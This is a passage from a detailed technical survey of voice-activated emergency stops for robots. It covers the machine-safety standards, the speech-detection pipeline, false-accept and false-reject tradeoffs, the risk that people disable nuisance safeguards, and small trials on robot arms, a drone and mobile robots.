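# Voice-activated emergency stops for AI robots: reliability under noise and spoofing

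## What an emergency stop is and how a robot hears a spoken one

A voice-activated emergency stop, or voice stop, is a spoken command, usually a single word such as "stop", meant to halt a robot in an emergency. It combines machine safety engineering with speech recognition, two fields that developed separately. Machine safety engineers have spent decades specifying in detail how the red button that halts a press or a robot arm must behave. Speech engineers build systems that recognize spoken words, and they expect those systems to be wrong some of the time. Whether a voice stop can serve as a safety control depends on how closely speech technology can meet what people already expect of the button.

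### What the standards require

The main standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an emergency stop as a function that is meant to "avert arising or reduce existing hazards to persons" (or damage to machinery or work in progress) and that must "be initiated by a single human action". The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since October 2025. A companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), IEC 60204-1, covers machines' electrical equipment. The current version is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), which is the sixth edition with one amendment. In late 2024, the catalogue entry for IEC (2016) listed a seventh edition in development.

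An emergency stop has to work for someone who is frightened and has no time, and most of the requirements follow from that. The function must be "available and operational at all times", and it must override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode, without hindering actions such as the release of trapped people. ISO also asks for a design that lets people use the stop without first weighing the consequences.

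Once triggered, an emergency stop must stay in effect. An ordinary button does this by latching, so it stays down after the hand is removed. No start command may take effect until somebody deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not set the machine moving. *Industrial robots*, a safety guide from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, adds that restarting requires a separate start device. The robot therefore moves again only after two deliberate acts, a reset and a start.

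ISO classes an emergency stop as a complementary measure, which must not replace fences, interlocked doors or other safeguards, because a person has to notice the danger and react before the stop can work. Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* quotes an American standard's statement that an emergency stop "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard". Even a voice stop that never misheard anyone would have this limit.

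### Ways of stopping

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately cuts power to the motors or disconnects them mechanically, and brakes if necessary. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

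BG RCI's *Not-Halt- und Not-Aus-Einrichtungen* (2024), guidance from the German accident insurer for the chemical and raw materials industries, allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately while the brakes engage. This is quick, but DGUV warns that it wears the brakes, which eventually makes the machine less safe. Category 1, a controlled stop, spares the brakes but relies on drive electronics that could fail during the stop and let the arm coast or even speed up. Designers therefore add a safe timer that cuts the power after a set interval, whatever the electronics are doing.

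An emergency stop can itself cause harm. BG RCI gives the example of a pump in a cooling circuit, where stopping it could set off a runaway chemical reaction. A two-legged household robot that loses motor power while standing will usually fall over, possibly onto the person who told it to stop.

Several other functions also bring a robot to rest, and everyday speech runs them together with the emergency stop.

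A **protective stop** is triggered by a sensor or a guard, for instance when someone breaks a light beam or opens a gate. The robot standard ISO 10218, as reproduced by the OPC Foundation, an industry body for machine communication, defines it as a stop that serves safeguarding and "retains the programme logic to facilitate a restart". One version is the monitored standstill, a category 2 stop. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, the robot may resume by itself after this stop once the system has established that no worker is left in the space. An emergency stop must never let the robot resume by itself, so the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) does not count pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners as emergency stop devices.

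An ordinary pause is part of normal operation. The current standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics*, published in February 2025, has a separate clause for this "normal stop," alongside those for emergency and protective stops. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions says the function is partly meant to keep people from misusing the emergency stop for routine halts.

Emergency switching off (*Not-Aus* in German) disconnects the electricity supply to protect people from shock. It is different from an emergency stop (*Not-Halt*), but BG RCI complains that people confuse the two German terms daily. Most machines have insulation and covers to prevent shocks, so they seldom need emergency switching off.

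How a spoken "stop" is classified depends on what the software does with the word. If the robot halts, keeps its motors powered and waits for the next instruction, it has paused, however urgently the speaker shouted.

### Does a voice command qualify?

ISO defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device". None of the lists of actuators cited below includes voice. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), since superseded, lists mushroom-shaped pushbuttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and, for certain uses, uncovered foot pedals. BG RCI gives essentially the same list for the 2015 edition. In the United States, the corresponding electrical standard, NFPA 79, accepts buttons, pull cords, foot switches and push bars, according to Control Design's *E-stop devices can take many forms* (2024).

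The wording arguably allows a spoken stop. In the 2006 version, the permitted types "include" those named, which leaves the list open. Foot pedals qualify, so "manually" cannot strictly mean by hand, and shouting a word is surely a single human action.

A voice stop doesn't fit easily among the listed devices, because in each of them a person moves a part that opens the electrical contacts. The 2006 edition requires "direct opening action", meaning that pressing the actuator forces the contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. It also requires a mechanical latch. A microphone has no contacts to force apart or part to latch. A touchscreen also fails, even though a person operates it by hand. NFPA 79 rules out on-screen stop buttons, and one of the engineers in Control Design explains that a touchscreen cannot directly open a contact, latch itself open and require a manual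 reset.

The standards permit wireless emergency stops, so electronics in the path are not in themselves the obstacle. But wireless stops still have a physical button. According to BG RCI's summary of IEC 60204-1, the machine itself must also have at least one emergency stop, people must be able to see whether the wireless one is working, and a lost connection must not reset a stop that someone has already triggered.

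Availability is probably the harder requirement for a voice stop to meet. The European Commission rejected the flap stop, a hinged cover with a red button that presses the ordinary stop button underneath, because someone can leave the flap open, which makes the stop unavailable when needed. Noise can also make a voice stop unavailable, and nobody can tell by looking at a microphone whether it would pick up their voice.

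The EU's Machinery Directive also requires the control to be clearly recognisable, easily visible and quickly accessible. A spoken stop is harder to recognise than a red button on a yellow background, because a visitor cannot see which word the robot responds to, in which language, or which robots in a shared room would stop.

Under the current wording, a voice command can start a stop but is not an emergency stop device. A manufacturer may add a voice stop but cannot use it to replace the required device.

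Household robots fall partly outside this framework. The 2025 industrial standard excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, which is being revised. A draft of the revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has clauses on stopping, restart interlocks and protection against unauthorised use, but leaves robot cleaners and lawnmowers to other standards. The final draft, ISO's *Robotics*, had reached the approval stage by June 2026. ISO 13850 is broader and covers all machines except hand-held ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

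### Why people want one anyway

A button only helps someone who can reach it. IDEC, a switch manufacturer, gives the recommended mounting height for hand-operated emergency stops as 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor. That height suits a standing operator but may be out of reach for someone the robot has just knocked down. To press a button on a mobile robot, a person has to move towards the hazard or chase it.

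A spoken stop can also help people who cannot press a button. Someone carrying a table with a robot cannot let go to press anything. In one accident OSHA describes, a robot pinned a worker between the back of its arm and a post. OSHA's suggested causes are poor fencing and a badly placed post, so better guarding is the first remedy. A pinned worker would still have reason to want a voice stop, though a crushed chest may make it hard to speak. Other people cannot press a button at all because of conditions such as paralysis or severe arthritis, and they are among those whom household robots could help most.

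According to BG RCI, one advantage of an emergency stop is that a bystander can use it to prevent an injury. People who see an accident coming tend to shout, and a robot that responded to the shout would make use of something they already do.

Older devices meet part of this demand. A pull cord can run the whole length of a machine. Control Design recommends a wireless stop, which the operator carries, for maintenance workers who cannot reach the fixed button. Programmers who work within a robot's reach hold a three-position enabling switch, described by DGUV, which lets the robot move only while they keep it in the middle position. A frightened programmer may let go or clench, and either action stops the robot. All of these devices require a working hand or foot, and usually some equipment that the person has remembered to carry. The case for a voice stop is strongest where people cannot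 meet those requirements, which is more often in a home than in a factory.

### From the mouth to the motors

A button's signal travels a short path, but a spoken command passes through a chain of components, any of which can lose it.

The robot picks up a spoken stop command through one or more microphones, which turn air pressure into an electrical signal that the system samples, typically 16,000 times a second. A microphone mounted on the robot also picks up noise from the robot's own motors and fans because it sits close to them.

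Software then **filters** the signal by subtracting the sound of the robot's own loudspeaker, suppressing steady noise and, if there are several microphones, favouring sound from one direction. Next, it cuts the signal into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the energy at each pitch in each slice. These steps usually help, but a filter that misclassifies a shout as noise removes it before it reaches any recogniser.

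Designers have three main options for finding the command:

- A **keyword spotter** is a small model that listens all the time for a few fixed words. It gives each stretch of sound a score for each word, and the system acts when the score passes a set threshold. It is fast and runs on a cheap chip inside the robot, but somebody who yells "whoa" instead of "stop" gets nothing.
- A **speech recogniser** turns speech into text, and a further program looks for commands in the text. It copes with more phrasings and can tell "stop" from "don't stop". Many recognisers wait for a pause before they settle on a transcript, which is awkward when the speaker is screaming continuously.
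- An **audio language model** takes in the sound directly and produces an answer or an action. It could in principle respond to "my hand's in there!", which contains no command at all. Such models are large, however, and often run in a distant data centre, so the stop may then depend on the internet connection.

Many voice assistants require a wake word, so the user must say the device's name before the command. This is a poor arrangement for an emergency because the user has to say two words when one should be enough, and if the system misses the name, it never processes the "stop".

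Some systems add **speaker verification**, which checks whether the voice belongs to a particular enrolled person. The software condenses the voice into a list of numbers, compares it with a stored list and accepts the speaker if the two are close enough.

The last link is the **motor controller**, and the reliability of the stop depends on which part of it receives the command. According to DGUV, the program that runs a robot's production tasks normally does not meet the safety requirements, which is why industrial robots have an independent protection system with two channels. If a voice system sends the stop command only to the task program, the command may have no effect when that program has crashed or is itself causing the dangerous movement. Wiring the voice system into the protection system avoids this weakness but does not make the earlier links more reliable.

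A shout stops the robot only if every link works, so its chance of success is the product of four chances: that the microphones capture it usably, that the recogniser then finds the word, that any speaker check accepts it, and that the motors stop. If, for illustration, each link worked 98 times in 100, about 92 shouts in 100 would stop the robot. An emergency stop also depends on a chain of links, but ISO requires it to meet at least performance level c, on a scale from a to e for how reliably a control system carries out a safety function.

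DGUV divides a robot's stopping time into reaction time, which is nearly constant for a given robot, and braking time, which grows with load, speed and reach. A voice stop adds the time needed to say the word and recognise it. If this adds half a second, an arm moving at 250 millimetres a second, the speed limit for setting-up work close to an industrial robot, travels another 12.5 centimetres before it begins to brake.

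### How it goes wrong

Each decision in the chain can produce two kinds of error. In a false accept, the system acts on a sound it should have ignored or mistakes an impostor for an enrolled speaker. In a false reject, it ignores a genuine command or rejects an enrolled speaker.

Three outcomes matter to the people around the robot. A false stop is a halt that nobody present needed or meant to cause. A blocked stop is a genuine stop command that fails because something kept the robot from hearing it. A false restart happens when a stopped robot resumes because of a command that did not come from anyone entitled to restart it.

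A false stop mostly wastes time, but if the word "stop" on television keeps triggering it, people will probably turn the voice stop off. If a stop is blocked, the person has to rely on the robot's other protections, with less time to use them. A false restart could be the worst of the three, because someone may have reached into the machine believing it was safe. It is also the easiest to rule out, by requiring someone to restart the robot with a physical control, as ISO already does after an emergency stop.

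## False accepts and false rejects

A keyword spotter scores how closely a sound matches the word "stop", but it can't establish for certain that somebody said it. The designer's choice of threshold for that score determines how many shouts the robot will miss and how often it will halt needlessly.

### Scores and thresholds

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, describe a simple phrase detector. They ran 40 recordings of people saying the chosen phrase through part of an existing speech recogniser, which turned each recording into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists to make a reference. For each new stretch of sound, the software computes another list and measures how closely its direction matches that of the reference, on a scale with a maximum of 1. If the score reaches the threshold, the software reports the phrase.

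Commercial products also compare a score with a threshold. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, read the internal settings of an Amazon Echo smart speaker. The Echo scored sounds from 0 to 1 and woke above 0.57. Scores between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as near misses and had no effect. While the Echo was playing music or handling a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because the extra sound lowers the scores of genuine wake words.

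Some genuine commands score low because the speaker mumbles or stands far away, and some other sounds score high because they resemble the command. When the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold can fully separate them. Lowering the threshold still accepts every sound that passed before and may accept more, so false accepts rise or stay level and false rejects fall or stay level. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

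*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) reports results for one detector at two settings, on recordings with little background noise. At the first setting, the detector caught 98.6% of the distress sounds and raised false alarms on 5.7% of the other sounds. At the second, false alarms fell to 1.0%, but missed distress sounds rose from 1.4% to 5.0%.

A better detector can reduce both errors because it separates real commands from other sounds more cleanly. In *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues (2025) compared six keyword spotters for a Yandex smart speaker. They set each one to 0.1 false accepts an hour, so that none could miss fewer wake words just by having a lower threshold. The basic version missed 7.5% of wake words, while the best one, which combined an ordinary microphone signal with a noise-cancelled one, missed 5.5%.

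### What the error rates count

Engineers count false rejects per spoken command, because a false reject can only happen when somebody gives a command. False accepts can happen whenever the robot is listening, so the natural unit is false accepts per hour.

Many papers instead count false accepts per test clip, which can make a detector look far better than it would be in a room. In *Scalable Keyword Spotting via Modular Network Expansion* (2026), for example, a small detector missed 2.7% of its core words on average, with the threshold set so that it wrongly accepted 1% of the clips containing other speech. If each clip lasted a second and people talked continuously, that rate would cause 36 false stops an hour.

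A detector's overall accuracy doesn't determine its false accept rate or its false reject rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 clips, of which 50 contain the word "stop". A detector that never triggers is right about the other 950 clips and scores 95%, but it is useless in an emergency. A detector that catches all 50 commands but also triggers on 50 of the other clips scores 95% too, and it might halt the robot every minute or so in a busy room.

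Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, studied a drone that listens for ten spoken commands, including "stop". A model trained on clean speech recognised 98% of clean test words but classed every clip of pure rotor noise as a command. Training on rotor noise mostly fixed this. Subtracting the background sound before recognition then raised average accuracy from 81% to 83%, but on continuous rotor noise the version with subtraction falsely detected a command 7.7 times an hour, compared with 0.8 for the version without it. When each version was allowed one false alarm an hour, with speech and rotors equally loud, the version with subtraction caught 75% of commands and the version without it caught 84%.

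Reports on robots often give only accuracy. For example, *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), which describes a robot arm that halts at a spoken "STOP", gives a mean accuracy of 97.9% for three people who each spoke 30 commands. With only 90 utterances, the 95% confidence interval runs from 92% to 100%. The average also does not show how often the arm would halt during an hour of ordinary conversation.

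### A year of false stops

A false-accept rate that suits a smart speaker can be a nuisance on a robot. Sensory, which sells wake-word software, says consumer products commonly aim for fewer than about 0.1 false accepts an hour and a false-reject rate of a few per cent. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe a real robot.

Suppose a factory robot works 250 eight-hour shifts a year and its voice stop makes 0.1 false accepts an hour. Over those 2,000 hours, the voice stop causes 200 false stops, or about four every five shifts. Suppose also that two real emergencies occur in the year and that the voice stop misses 5% of commands. It then makes an average of 1.9 genuine stops a year, which is under 1% of all its stops.

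A formula in *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2025), a paper about detecting words from brain recordings, can be rearranged to give the share of stops that are genuine as *Rλ* / (*Rλ* + *F*), where *R* is the fraction of commands the detector catches, *λ* is the number of real commands per hour and *F* is the number of false accepts per hour. Because *λ* is only 0.001 here, catching every command instead of 95% would hardly change the share. For half of the stops to be genuine, the false-accept rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 1,050 hours.

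If the voice stop has a 5% chance of missing each command, and the misses are independent, there is about a 10% chance that it fails in at least one of the two emergencies.

At the same rate, a household robot that listens for 16 hours a day would have 584 false accepts a year. Most might go unnoticed if the robot stands still for most of the day, since a false accept interrupts it only when it is moving.

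### How often real devices misfire

The best-known measurements of false accepts come from smart speakers, and two of the largest studies date from 2020. Their results are out of date for current products, but the study designs are still instructive.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, put seven smart speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them 134 hours of television dialogue, over a million words. A camera recorded when each device lit up, and the researchers used the captions to exclude moments when someone on screen had said the wake word. They ran the experiment twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The devices woke by mistake up to 0.95 times an hour.

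When the researchers replayed the passages that had set off a device, usually ten more times, most triggered it again in fewer than a quarter of the runs. These passages probably score close to the threshold, so a slight change in the recording is enough to push them across. A single test with no reaction is therefore weak evidence that a phrase won't trigger a robot.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber by playing thirteen 24-hour samples of television series, news and speech recordings. Two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related one. Microsoft's "Cortana" device had 197 accidental triggers, about one every hour and a half, while Apple's "Hey Siri" had eight. The Echo had 99 when its wake word was "Alexa", 77 with "Computer", 57 with "Amazon" and 43 with "Echo". Many triggers sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa"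 and "a city" for "Hey Siri", but a car horn in *The Simpsons* also triggered Alexa. Six hours of environmental noise without speech or music caused no accidental triggers.

In the same study's 96 hours of news, broadcasters actually said "Amazon" 62 times, meaning either the company or the rainforest. Those activations weren't recognition errors, since the smart speaker correctly detected a word that nobody had addressed to it. "Stop" is a far more common word, so a robot that halted whenever anyone said it would have false stops even with perfect recognition.

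More recent detectors vary widely. *Open-source wake word training in a single command* (Pham, 2026) compares a detector from Pham's company, LiveKit, with an older open-source one, openWakeWord. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they show that adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a weak detector. In LiveKit's *Wake word detection for voice-enabled applications*, no openWakeWord setting brought false accepts down to the target. The table also shows what each rate would mean over the 2,000 hours of the factory example.

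| Detector | False accepts per hour | Commands missed | False accepts in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saladukha and colleagues, best version | 0.1 | 5.5% | 200 |
| Pham, LiveKit's detector | 0.08 | 14% | 160 |
| Pham, openWakeWord | 8.5 | 31% | 17,000 |
| Kim and colleagues, full model | 0.47 | 4.5% | 940 |
| Kim and colleagues, compressed model | 0.26 | 6.7% | 520 |
| Lin and colleagues, plain version, speech as loud as rotors | 1 | 16% | 2,000 |

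The rows can't be ranked because the words, rooms and test sounds differ. None of these detectors has both at most 0.1 false accepts an hour and a miss rate below 5%, so the figures in the factory example are slightly better than the best published ones.

The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the sounds around the robot. The drone's one false alarm an hour applies to rotor noise alone. When Lin and colleagues added recorded everyday sounds such as footsteps, alarms and traffic, every version triggered between 25 and 50 times an hour. Nearby speech triggered them more than 100 times an hour, although some of that speech contained the command words. Using similar sounds as counterexamples in training roughly halved these rates.

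Audio language models, which need no fixed command word, still produce false accepts and false rejects. *ProactiveAudioBench* (2026) tested such models on instructions to listen for a given event and respond when it occurred. Some open models caught a fairly high share of events, but only 1.9% to 7.7% of their responses met the request. Closed models were more precise but still missed events and raised false alarms.

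### Setting the threshold by cost

Since no threshold removes both errors, the designer has to decide how many false stops are worth putting up with to avoid a miss. Decision theory gives a rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that a sound is a real command, *C*_false the cost of a false stop and *C*_miss the cost of a miss. If the robot stops, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. If it carries on, the expected cost is *p* × *C*_miss. Stopping is cheaper when

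*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If missing a stop command is 1,000 times as bad as stopping falsely, the robot should stop whenever the probability that someone gave the command exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

The designer has to use test data to convert the detector's raw score into this probability, because an Echo score of 0.57 does not mean a 57% chance that someone said "Alexa". Commands are so rare that even a probability of 0.001 takes considerable evidence. Two emergencies in 2,000 hours amount to about one command per 3.6 million seconds. To raise the probability of a command in a given second to 0.001, the detected sound must be about 3,600 times as likely to occur when someone gives a command as when no one does.

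On these assumptions, the voice stop in the factory example is worth having, even though over 99% of its stops are false. If each false stop costs one unit, false stops cost 200 units a year. Catching 1.9 emergencies a year saves 1,900 units, provided that nothing else would have stopped the robot in time. The voice stop breaks even when a missed emergency costs about 105 times as much as a false stop.

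The factor of 1,000 is invented, but the direction seems right. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) rates an unrecognised stop request "High" because the arm keeps moving when the patient or radiographer asks it to stop.

False stops can also be dangerous, especially for legged robots. In one set of test runs in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), about 5% of a humanoid robot's attempts to stop failed. If the failure rate were similar in ordinary work, which it may not be, 200 false stops a year would lead to about ten failed stops. Any estimate of the harm from false stops on such a robot should therefore include occasional falls.

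### When people switch it off

People remember earlier false stops, and after many of them somebody may disable the voice stop. It will then miss every command, however good its detector is. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it treats every false stop as a separate loss of fixed size.

There is good evidence, though from other devices, that people disable safety devices that get in their way. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that someone had bypassed or disabled safeguards on 27% of machines, and permanently on 10%. DGUV reported that an earlier German study had put the share at 37% or more of stationary industrial machines. These are estimates by people who chose to take part, so the exact percentages are uncertain. EUROGIP's *Germany*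 (2022) puts injuries from bypassed or disabled safeguards at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal.

The survey results fit the objection. According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, people usually defeat safeguards because the safety concept makes their work difficult and they come to see the safeguard as a nuisance. Forty-five per cent of respondents said that people often or permanently defeat movable guards, which someone has to open and close. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less. The tasks they named most often were clearing faults, setting up and repair. These tasks also bring people close to a moving machine, where a voice stop would be most useful.

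Smoke alarms are perhaps a closer comparison, because they too react to a signal that often comes from something harmless. According to a 2015 fact sheet from the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), when an installed smoke alarm failed to sound in a home fire, its batteries were missing or disconnected 46% of the time, and people had disconnected them mainly because of nuisance alarms. UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* lists cooking in particular as a cause. In a survey by First Alert (2024), 41% of respondents said they had disconnected an alarm after a nuisance alarm. First Alert has an interest in a high number because it sells alarms designed to avoid nuisance alarms, but its finding is consistent with the fire statistics.

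None of these figures shows how many false stops people will tolerate before they turn off a voice stop, but even a small effect on how often it is turned off would change the calculation. Suppose each false stop adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that the voice stop is off when someone needs it. A working voice stop saves 1,900 units a year in the factory example, so each false stop loses another 1.9 units on top of the original one. This almost triples the total loss per false stop and raises the probability threshold from 0.001 to about 0.003.

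The cost rule therefore still holds despite the objection, but a designer who counts only lost production will set the threshold too low. A second check on each detection can remove some false stops, but it also rejects some genuine commands. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tested such a filter on interactions that an earlier system had got wrong. The filter blocked 40% of the unintended activations but also rejected about 30% of the genuine requests.

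Making each false stop less disruptive may be more promising. The robot could come to a controlled halt with its motors still powered, and someone could end the halt by pressing a button on the robot. This interrupts work far less than a full emergency stop, so people would have less reason to switch the voice stop off, and the designer could keep the detector sensitive.

If they switch off the voice stop, others may not find out. DGUV warns that permanently defeated safeguards endanger people who do not know about them. A missing guard is visible, but a robot looks the same with its voice stop disabled, so a visitor might find out only when the robot fails to respond to a shouted command.

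## Tests of voice stops on robots

Most measurements of how often machines misrecognize spoken commands use recordings rather than robots. On a robot, a stop signal must also reach the motors after the word is detected, and the robot keeps moving until it does. Trials on real robots are small, most with a few dozen stop commands or fewer. The systems also differ in how they relay the command from the microphone to the motors, which affects both the delay and what can go wrong.

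### Two routes to the motors

A designer can give the stop its own detector, which listens for "stop" and little else and signals the motor controller directly. Alternatively, the speech recogniser or AI model that handles the robot's other instructions can handle the stop too. This costs less, because the robot already has the recogniser, and it allows more wordings. But the stop then fails whenever ordinary instructions fail, and people may well need to stop a robot when the rest of its software is malfunctioning.

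*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) describes a puzzle-building robot arm that takes Korean voice commands, including an emergency stop. The arm sends the sound over the internet to OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, which got 94% of commands right. If the connection drops, a local recogniser takes over, but it got only 78% of basic commands right. By those figures, a command is more than three times as likely to fail during an outage.

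The AI model may also be busy when someone says "stop". In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, the two planners that direct the arm averaged about seven seconds a step. Waiting for a step to finish could delay a stop by seconds, so the researchers let the word "stop" skip the planner. Similarly, in *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands*, Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters (2023) used an arm that queues ordinary commands but puts a stop command ahead of them.

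Even a model used only to recognize stop commands may crash or misidentify a short word. A stop command routed through an AI model also depends on that model complying.

A separate detector still depends on any component it shares with the rest of the system. A voice stop that bypasses the planner, for example, still fails if the shared recogniser is down. Sentler's (2022) bachelor's thesis from Hamburg, *Detektion von Sprachbefehlen auf Edge-Geräten*, argues for putting the voice stop on its own hardware, so that faults elsewhere can't affect it and its response time stays predictable. A detector on its own hardware can still miss the stop word, and it may do so more often than a general recogniser because it is usually a much smaller model.

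### Trials of separate detectors

In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) tested a separate detector for the words "stop" and "pause" on a small robot arm mounted beside a wheelchair tray. The arm brings objects towards the body of a user who often can't push it away. Ordinary requests begin with a wake phrase and go to Google's Gemini, an online AI model, which turns a sentence such as "bring the cup up so I can drink" into a structured instruction. A program with fixed rules checks the instruction before the arm moves. The stop detector runs on a laptop, listens all the time without a wake phrase, and signals the arm's control program directly.

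Testers said "stop" 20 times while the arm was approaching its target, and the arm halted every time. The median delay from the end of the word to the last movement of any joint was 210 milliseconds.

Lab members did the testing with a fixed set-up, and a study with wheelchair users was still under ethical review. Xiao and Cossovich give no rate of false stops. This is a serious gap, because the microphone picks up a caregiver's conversation as easily as the user's. The detector runs on openWakeWord, which made 8.5 false accepts an hour in LiveKit's comparison. LiveKit tested a wake phrase, so the figure may not carry over to "stop", but it is a good reason to measure the rate of false stops. The separation is also incomplete, because the stop signal goes to the same control program that moves the arm.

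Sentler designed a stop-command detector for Husky, a mobile robot with a gripper arm that was meant to move among pedestrians. The detector runs on a computer smaller than a bank card and uses four microphones. It was never tried on the robot and only turned a ring of lamps red when it recognised a stop command, so the trials tested recognition but not stopping. Sentler set a one-second limit for processing but did not measure the processing time.

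To trigger the detector, a person says the robot's name, waits a second and says "stop". A man and a woman each did this ten times in a quiet room and ten times outdoors, always from two metres away. The outdoor tests had city sounds in the background, such as traffic and children playing, from more than ten metres away. Sentler trained one version of the detector on recordings of English speakers and another on synthetic German and English speech.

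| Result out of 20 | Trained on recordings | Trained on synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the name, indoors | 20 | 15 |
| Recognised name and stop command, indoors | 19 | 13 |
| Recognised the name, outdoors | 14 | 10 |
| Recognised name and stop command, outdoors | 7 | 5 |
| False detection in a minute without speech from the tester, outdoors | 3 | 16 |
| False detection in a minute of other speech, outdoors | 5 | 18 |

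The better version fell from 19 successes indoors to 7 outdoors. Noise hides some parts of a word and resembles others. The need to say a name as well as "stop" probably accounts for many of the failures. In separate outdoor trials of the name alone, the detector missed it 6 times out of 20, and each such miss would have blocked the stop. If "stop" alone had been enough, the success rate might have been closer to half, based on comparing the 7 successes with the 14 trials in which the detector recognized the name, though the two counts come from different trials.

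The false detections work out to at least 9 an hour when the tester was silent and at least 15 when the tester spoke, since a minute could contain more than one. Sentler counted any keyword, including the name alone, but the robot would have stopped only on the name followed by "stop", so false stops would have been rarer. Requiring the name therefore reduces false stops but causes more misses. Sentler considered the English version suitable for a research setting but not for the general public.

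Before building the detector, Sentler surveyed 54 people, mostly acquaintances and fellow students. About 80% were aged 20 to 39. The questionnaire showed a robot racing towards a busy road and another heading for a blind person, and asked respondents what they would do. About 62% of the answers were some form of shouting, and 12% were running to the robot and pressing its button. Respondents without a technical background answered similarly.

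Respondents answered differently when asked more abstractly which triggers made sense for an emergency stop. They picked the button most often, and only just over half picked voice commands. The pictured scenes are probably a better guide to behaviour, although respondents chose their answers at leisure rather than in an emergency. Most respondents (61%) would let anyone stop a robot, while the rest would leave it to technicians or the owner.

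The most common answer to the scenes was a plain "stop" (31%), followed by the robot's name plus "stop" (26%). Sentler still required the name, because a plain "stop" would halt every robot within earshot. This looks like the wrong choice for an emergency. Halting a few extra robots usually does little harm, but the finished detector would miss anyone who left out the name, as most of the shouters in the survey said they would.

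### Trials through the general recogniser

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* tests a voice stop on a Universal Robots UR3e arm. The system sends all speech to a commercial transcription service, and a program then looks for "stop" in the text and passes the command on without consulting the planner. The average delay was 1.41 ± 0.14 seconds. The researchers report that the system detected the stop command reliably in all trials, but their recognition test contained only three stop commands, one from each participant. The arm resumes when someone says "okay", which makes a false restart easy.

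Oh and colleagues report that their recogniser detected 100% of stop commands but do not give the number of trials. Stopping took 1.2 seconds on average, including deceleration. Elsewhere they write that every emergency stop, including the spoken one, takes effect within 100 milliseconds. The 1.2-second figure is more believable, because the software collects sound in one-second pieces before sending it. They also kept a physical button that cuts the power.

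Voice stops can be slow even when the recogniser is close to the robot and doesn't depend on the internet. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024), in *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants*, ran Whisper on their own powerful workstation to control an arm that holds tissue for a surgeon. "Stop" took an average of 1.29 seconds over 30 repetitions, measured from the end of the command to the start of the robot's response. It was one of the faster commands, and "pull less" took 2.5 seconds.

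The surgical system's matching rule could also make it reject a repeated shout of "stop" in an emergency. The software counts the words it would have to add, remove or change to turn the transcript into each permitted command, then divides by the number of words in that command. "Stop stop stop" has an error of 200%, because the software must remove two words to get "stop", while a single wrong word, such as "shop", has an error of only 100%. Any threshold strict enough to reject "shop" would therefore also reject the repeated shout, unless an earlier step removes the repeats. A test in which people calmly say "stop" once would not reveal this problem.

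Telkes and colleagues had one non-native English speaker say "stop robot" and "stop execution" ten times each in quiet, and again with background noise like that of a busy restaurant. The recogniser correctly identified all 40 commands. Some other commands did worse in the noise, and "open tool" was recognised only 7 times out of 10. The researchers had tailored the recogniser's vocabulary to the commands they expected, which presumably helped. They don't report how long the robot took to stop after a command. Both stop phrases are also longer than what a frightened person is likely to shout.

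A factory could also connect a spoken stop to the controller that runs the whole plant. Kiangala and Wang (2022), in *An Experimental Safety Response Mechanism for an Autonomous Moving Robot*, proposed this for emergencies when nobody is near a button. In their simulation, the spoken word "emergency" set a value in a Siemens industrial controller, which then switched off the plant and its robots. They showed how to connect such a stop, but they assumed a long-range microphone with noise suppression and so did not test the hardest part, which is picking up the word at a distance and over noise.

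### A forklift and a tractor

The most realistic trial, and one of the oldest, dates from around 2010. *Spoken Command of Large Mobile Robots in Outdoor Environments*, by Chuangsuwanich, Cyphers and colleagues, describes a robotic forklift for military supply depots, fitted with four sets of microphones. The researchers first aimed to make the forklift stop when anyone shouted at it, and later added ordinary commands. For the evaluation they used 130 minutes of recordings from a real depot, with construction noise nearby and people shouting from several metres away or speaking through a megaphone from 30 metres.

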